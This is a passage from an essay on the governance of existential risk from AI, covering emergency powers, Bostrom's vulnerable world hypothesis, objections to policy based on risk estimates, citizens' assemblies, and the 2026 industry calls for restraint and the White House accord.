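This is a good argument for time limits on emergency powers, but it does not show that humanity has no common interests. An engineered plague would harm nearly everyone. People's interests diverge over who gets the vaccine first, whose laboratories close and who inspects them. A government that claims to act for humanity still has to answer those questions.

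The fear of emergency powers has some historical support. Cremer and Kemp describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments use a crisis to reassert their authority. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials later used it to justify collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2014 a federal oversight board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which those records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. But the same board found a separate programme, aimed at foreigners abroad, valuable, so the record of surveillance is mixed.

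Cremer and Kemp's other main example is nuclear weapons. The danger of sudden war led the United States to give the president alone the power to order a nuclear attack, and to build an unprecedented system of military secrecy. They doubt that either made the country safer. Sears could answer that this was national security, the approach he wanted to replace with existential security. Hobson and Corry could reply that the same officials would probably run existential security too.

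### The vulnerable world

The field's best-known case for exceptional measures is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

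Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other scientists would have discovered it independently. They also could not have removed all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

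His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, or something equally bad.

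| Danger | Bostrom's example | What might protect people |
|---|---|---|
| A single person can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from household materials | Close monitoring of individuals in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | A nuclear arsenal that can strike without fear of retaliation | Global institutions that can control states |
| Small harms by many people add up | A climate much more sensitive to emissions | Limits that every country has to enforce |
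| A well-meant experiment goes wrong | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution, provided that nobody less careful follows |

The surveillance that made the paper notorious mainly concerns the first row. Bostrom wrote that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, might be impossible to deter. Halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps only 5–10%, because some weapons would need only one willing user. He therefore imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and "freedom officers" decide whether to send a drone or the police.

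Such a system would accuse many innocent people. If it caught all 8,000 plotters but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom suggested that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning innocent people at that same ratio.

He argued that it might be too late to act once the danger was proven, because a system like this would take years to build and the instructions for a weapon could spread in hours. Governments might build the system in advance and leave it switched off. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admitted that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch the system on. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use it.

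He considered it an open question whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. The hypothesis gave a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but he did not judge whether that reason outweighed the reasons against them. He also suggested starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies.

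### Whether Bostrom recommended it

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom "argues for the need for" extreme surveillance and call it his "preferred solution", which leaves out most of his qualifications. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is an essay critical of the proposal, and its author conceded in the discussion below it that some of its wording on the same point had been "a little sloppy".

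Cremer and Kemp acknowledge in a note that some people read Bostrom's paper as speculation, but they answer that he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top, and promoted the idea in a TED talk and a magazine article. In the box, Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In the TED conversation, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, he also spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

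So they misdescribe his conclusion, but their worry about how others might use it is reasonable. A minister looking for a justification could quote the box and ignore the qualifications. That risk is a reason to describe a remedy's dangers in as much detail as its benefits, but Bostrom wrote that he would say "almost nothing" about the downsides because they were already well known. The risk alone is a poor reason not to discuss the problem, since a minister could misuse almost any study of a serious danger.

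Another objection follows from Bostrom's own priorities. His threshold for devastation is well below an existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from losing 15% of its members. A worldwide dictatorship, however, might be permanent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a black-ball disaster that surveillance would prevent, and that one in ten such disasters would be existential. Surveillance then reduces existential risk by one percentage point. If it also raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two points, it does badly under maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom could answer that a careful system built in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic, which would change the two-point estimate.

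Bostrom wrote that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. Hobson and Corry fear this outcome. Bostrom was describing what would work, not what would be right, so his argument doesn't explain what would entitle that superpower to rule, which the people living under it would want to know.

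Few of the measures now being discussed for AI resemble freedom tags, because the most capable models need data centres, and inspectors can watch those instead of everyone.

### Restricting people on the strength of a guess

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even modest restrictions need a better justification than the field's probability estimates can provide. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, they say a government that bans the release of AI models that anyone may download and change has to explain the sacrifice to the people and companies who would have benefited.

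Their argument runs as follows:

1. A government that restricts people must be able to justify the restriction to them.
2. If it relies on a probability, the justification must include good grounds for that probability.
3. A forecaster can provide such grounds from similar past events, from a reliable theory, or from a record of accurate judgement.
4. None of these is available for extinction caused by AI.
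5. Governments should therefore not base restrictions on estimates of that risk.

They accept estimates of the danger from asteroids, but for AI they find neither similar events nor a reliable theory on which to base an estimate. The forecasters in the persuasion tournament also disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times smaller.

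They argue that a good record would not settle the matter either. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If the two answered different questions, about events of every likelihood, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the better one was 95% certain to have the higher score under a common scoring rule. If they answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, they would need only one or two thousand. Somebody could organise such a test, but a person who judged dam failures well might still be wrong about AI.

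The fourth step is a strong criticism of precise figures. The second step does less to undermine restrictions in general, because a government can justify a rule without a probability. After scientists learned in the 1970s to combine DNA from different organisms, nobody could calculate the chance of creating a dangerous germ. US officials still restricted the riskiest government-funded experiments, then relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. They could explain to a biologist what might go wrong, why the precautions would help and what evidence would change their minds.

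Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities for rare and distant events, including in policy. She discloses at the start that she works for the forecasting website Metaculus. Defenders of explicit estimates can add that an official who refuses to state one still relies on one implicitly.

### Risks that nobody agreed to take

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justification on the government that restricts, but a company that builds a dangerous machine also puts other people at risk. If its own engineers think the machine has a 1% chance of killing everyone and they go ahead, they expose eight billion people to a risk that hardly any of them accepted. Those people can ask the company for a justification too, and "nobody can estimate the danger" would not be a satisfying answer.

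This reply does not prove that the government should intervene, because the mere possibility of disaster is not enough to justify intervention. There is now more evidence of danger from AI than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, above all the break-ins of 2026, but this evidence does not give a probability of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. A rule that made companies report serious AI accidents might pass this test because it would also help prevent fraud. A long pause would always fail, even if it were expected to prevent far more deaths than it caused, because the test treats the risk as zero whenever a measure has drawbacks and no other benefit.

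The same uncertainty is also a problem for supporters of a pause. A government that chose one would have to defend its estimate of the lives saved to the families of people who died waiting for treatment. It might reasonably ask for stronger evidence as a measure becomes more burdensome, harder to reverse and more unequal in its effects. Requiring accident reports needs much less justification than closing an industry, which in turn needs less than making everyone wear a camera.

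Consent is even harder to establish for people who do not yet exist. As Bostrom argued, they cannot vote, though today's decisions may determine whether they ever live. Wales has tried to give later generations a voice through a 2015 law, under which a Future Generations Commissioner can review what public bodies do and recommend changes, but cannot overrule them. This limit is sensible, because if each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people had a vote, they would always outvote the living, and whoever claimed to speak for them would make every decision.

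### Asking citizens

Cremer and Kemp want the field's policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval. They argue that people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to take it, that diverse groups make better judgements, and that democracies prevent extreme mistakes. They consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a cosmic utopia.

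The claim about judgement relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better, but people disagree about whether a permanent technological plateau would be a disaster. It also requires members who can improve on one another's answers. Majority voting depends on its members' ability too. If 1,001 people vote independently, the majority will be right about 74% of the time when each person has a 51% chance of being right, but only 26% of the time when each has a 49% chance. Nobody knows which of these is closer for a question about superintelligence.

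The evidence is mixed on whether democracy acts as a fail-safe. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies have avoided famines and seldom fight one another. But the US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and Bostrom expects voters to demand mass detention after a catastrophe. A frightened majority may not prevent the "stomp reflex", in which governments abuse their powers in an emergency. Assemblies might do better because their members have time to hear objections, which is a reason to hold them before an emergency.

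An early example of residents judging risky research comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council halted some of Harvard's planned DNA experiments, and the city appointed a small board of residents, most with no expertise in the subject, to examine them. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended allowing the work with stricter precautions than the federal government required. The council passed a law on those lines in 1977. City officials had chosen the members rather than drawing lots, so they were not a fair sample of residents. But they understood the technical dispute well enough to produce a workable rule, and the council had the power to adopt it.

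France held a much larger exercise on climate change. Organisers telephoned people at random and selected 150 who roughly matched the population. Over seven sessions from October 2019 to June 2020, the members drew up 149 proposals for cutting emissions fairly. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected some, and ministers and parliament weakened others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. They also wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime, but parliament created a lesser offence. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

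The exercises on AI have been smaller or had less influence. During Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a People's Panel on AI, with 11 members chosen by lot to reflect the population of England. The panel called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part in it, but the government had no duty to respond. Eleven people are also too few to represent a country. If the public were evenly divided on a question, a random panel of that size would split eight to three or more unevenly about 23% of the time.

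A deliberative poll measures opinion on a larger scale. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time for discussion, and survey them again. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta chose the subject, and the participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful systems.

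The organisers of an assembly have considerable influence over it because they choose the question and the experts. Existential risk researchers could hold an assembly on how to reduce the danger from AI and never ask whether its members consider the danger serious. One remedy is to have supporters and critics agree on the briefing material and let members call their own witnesses.

Some dangers are also hard to discuss in public. In Bostrom's story about the easy bomb, a government could not explain why it was banning physics without telling everyone how to make the bomb. It therefore could not give the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor require. Courts face a milder version of this problem when they hear secret evidence. A parliament could decide in advance, and in public, which powers officials may use in such a case, when those powers expire, and which independent people will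 see the evidence.

### Whether talk of extinction hides other harms

An unelected group might also divert everyone else's attention. The forum essay *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that a focus on extinction distracts people from harms they can already observe. Many critics of AI companies make the same objection, and some suspect the companies of encouraging the distraction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about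 present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about biased hiring software. But people can say they are worried about two problems without choosing between them, while a lawmaker who has time for one bill must choose, and so must a foundation with $10 million to spend. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage.

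Researchers could test the objection as it applies to lawmakers by comparing what committees discussed before and after prominent warnings about extinction, to see whether hearings on discrimination or fraud became rarer. They would have to allow for everything else that changed at the same time. To test it for funders, researchers would need to know what donors would otherwise have supported, because a donor who gives to AI safety instead of a museum has taken nothing from people harmed by today's AI. Some measures would serve both causes. For example, an outside auditor can check a model for bias as well as for dangerous abilities.

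### Who decided in 2026

In 2026 AI companies and their staff began to call for restraint themselves. Employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed on its own to taking in outside evaluators. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026), Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

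A company can slow its own work without the public's permission, and nobody else has to share its estimate of the risk. But if the leading companies agreed to delay a new generation of AI, they would be making much the same choice as a government that imposed a pause, with the same effects on patients waiting for a treatment, and voters could not remove them. They might also use safety as an excuse to limit competition. Such an agreement would have little democratic authority unless elected governments approved and supervised it.

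Altman and Amodei also took their warnings to the UN Security Council, as *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (Associated Press, 2026) reported. This closely fits the Copenhagen School's description, because prominent speakers told the body responsible for international security about a danger to everyone. They were also building the technology, so they knew a great deal about it and had a large financial interest in how governments responded.

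Six days later, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Because the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, it did not need a vote in Congress. It therefore avoids the coercion that concerns Narayanan and Kapoor, but gives the public no means of holding a company to its promise.

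On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (*Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, Gizmodo, 2026). The appointment fits Cremer and Kemp's warning that securitisation tends to place an issue under unelected military and intelligence officials. The rest of their warning does not yet fit, because Trump has opposed restrictions on AI and has not claimed emergency powers to impose them.

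Polls from before these events suggest that many people wanted more control than a voluntary accord provides. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, published the same year, 70% thought AI needed regulation. In a third poll from 2025, 64% of 2,000 American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned that poll.

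Supporting safety is easy when a pollster mentions no downside. A respondent who wants slower development might change her mind if it delayed a cancer drug, or if she expected China to continue without pausing. Another might want a complete halt after reading about the break-in at Hugging Face. A deliberative poll could ask the same people about these trade-offs before and after they heard the arguments, and could include people in countries that have no large AI company and no part in the negotiations.
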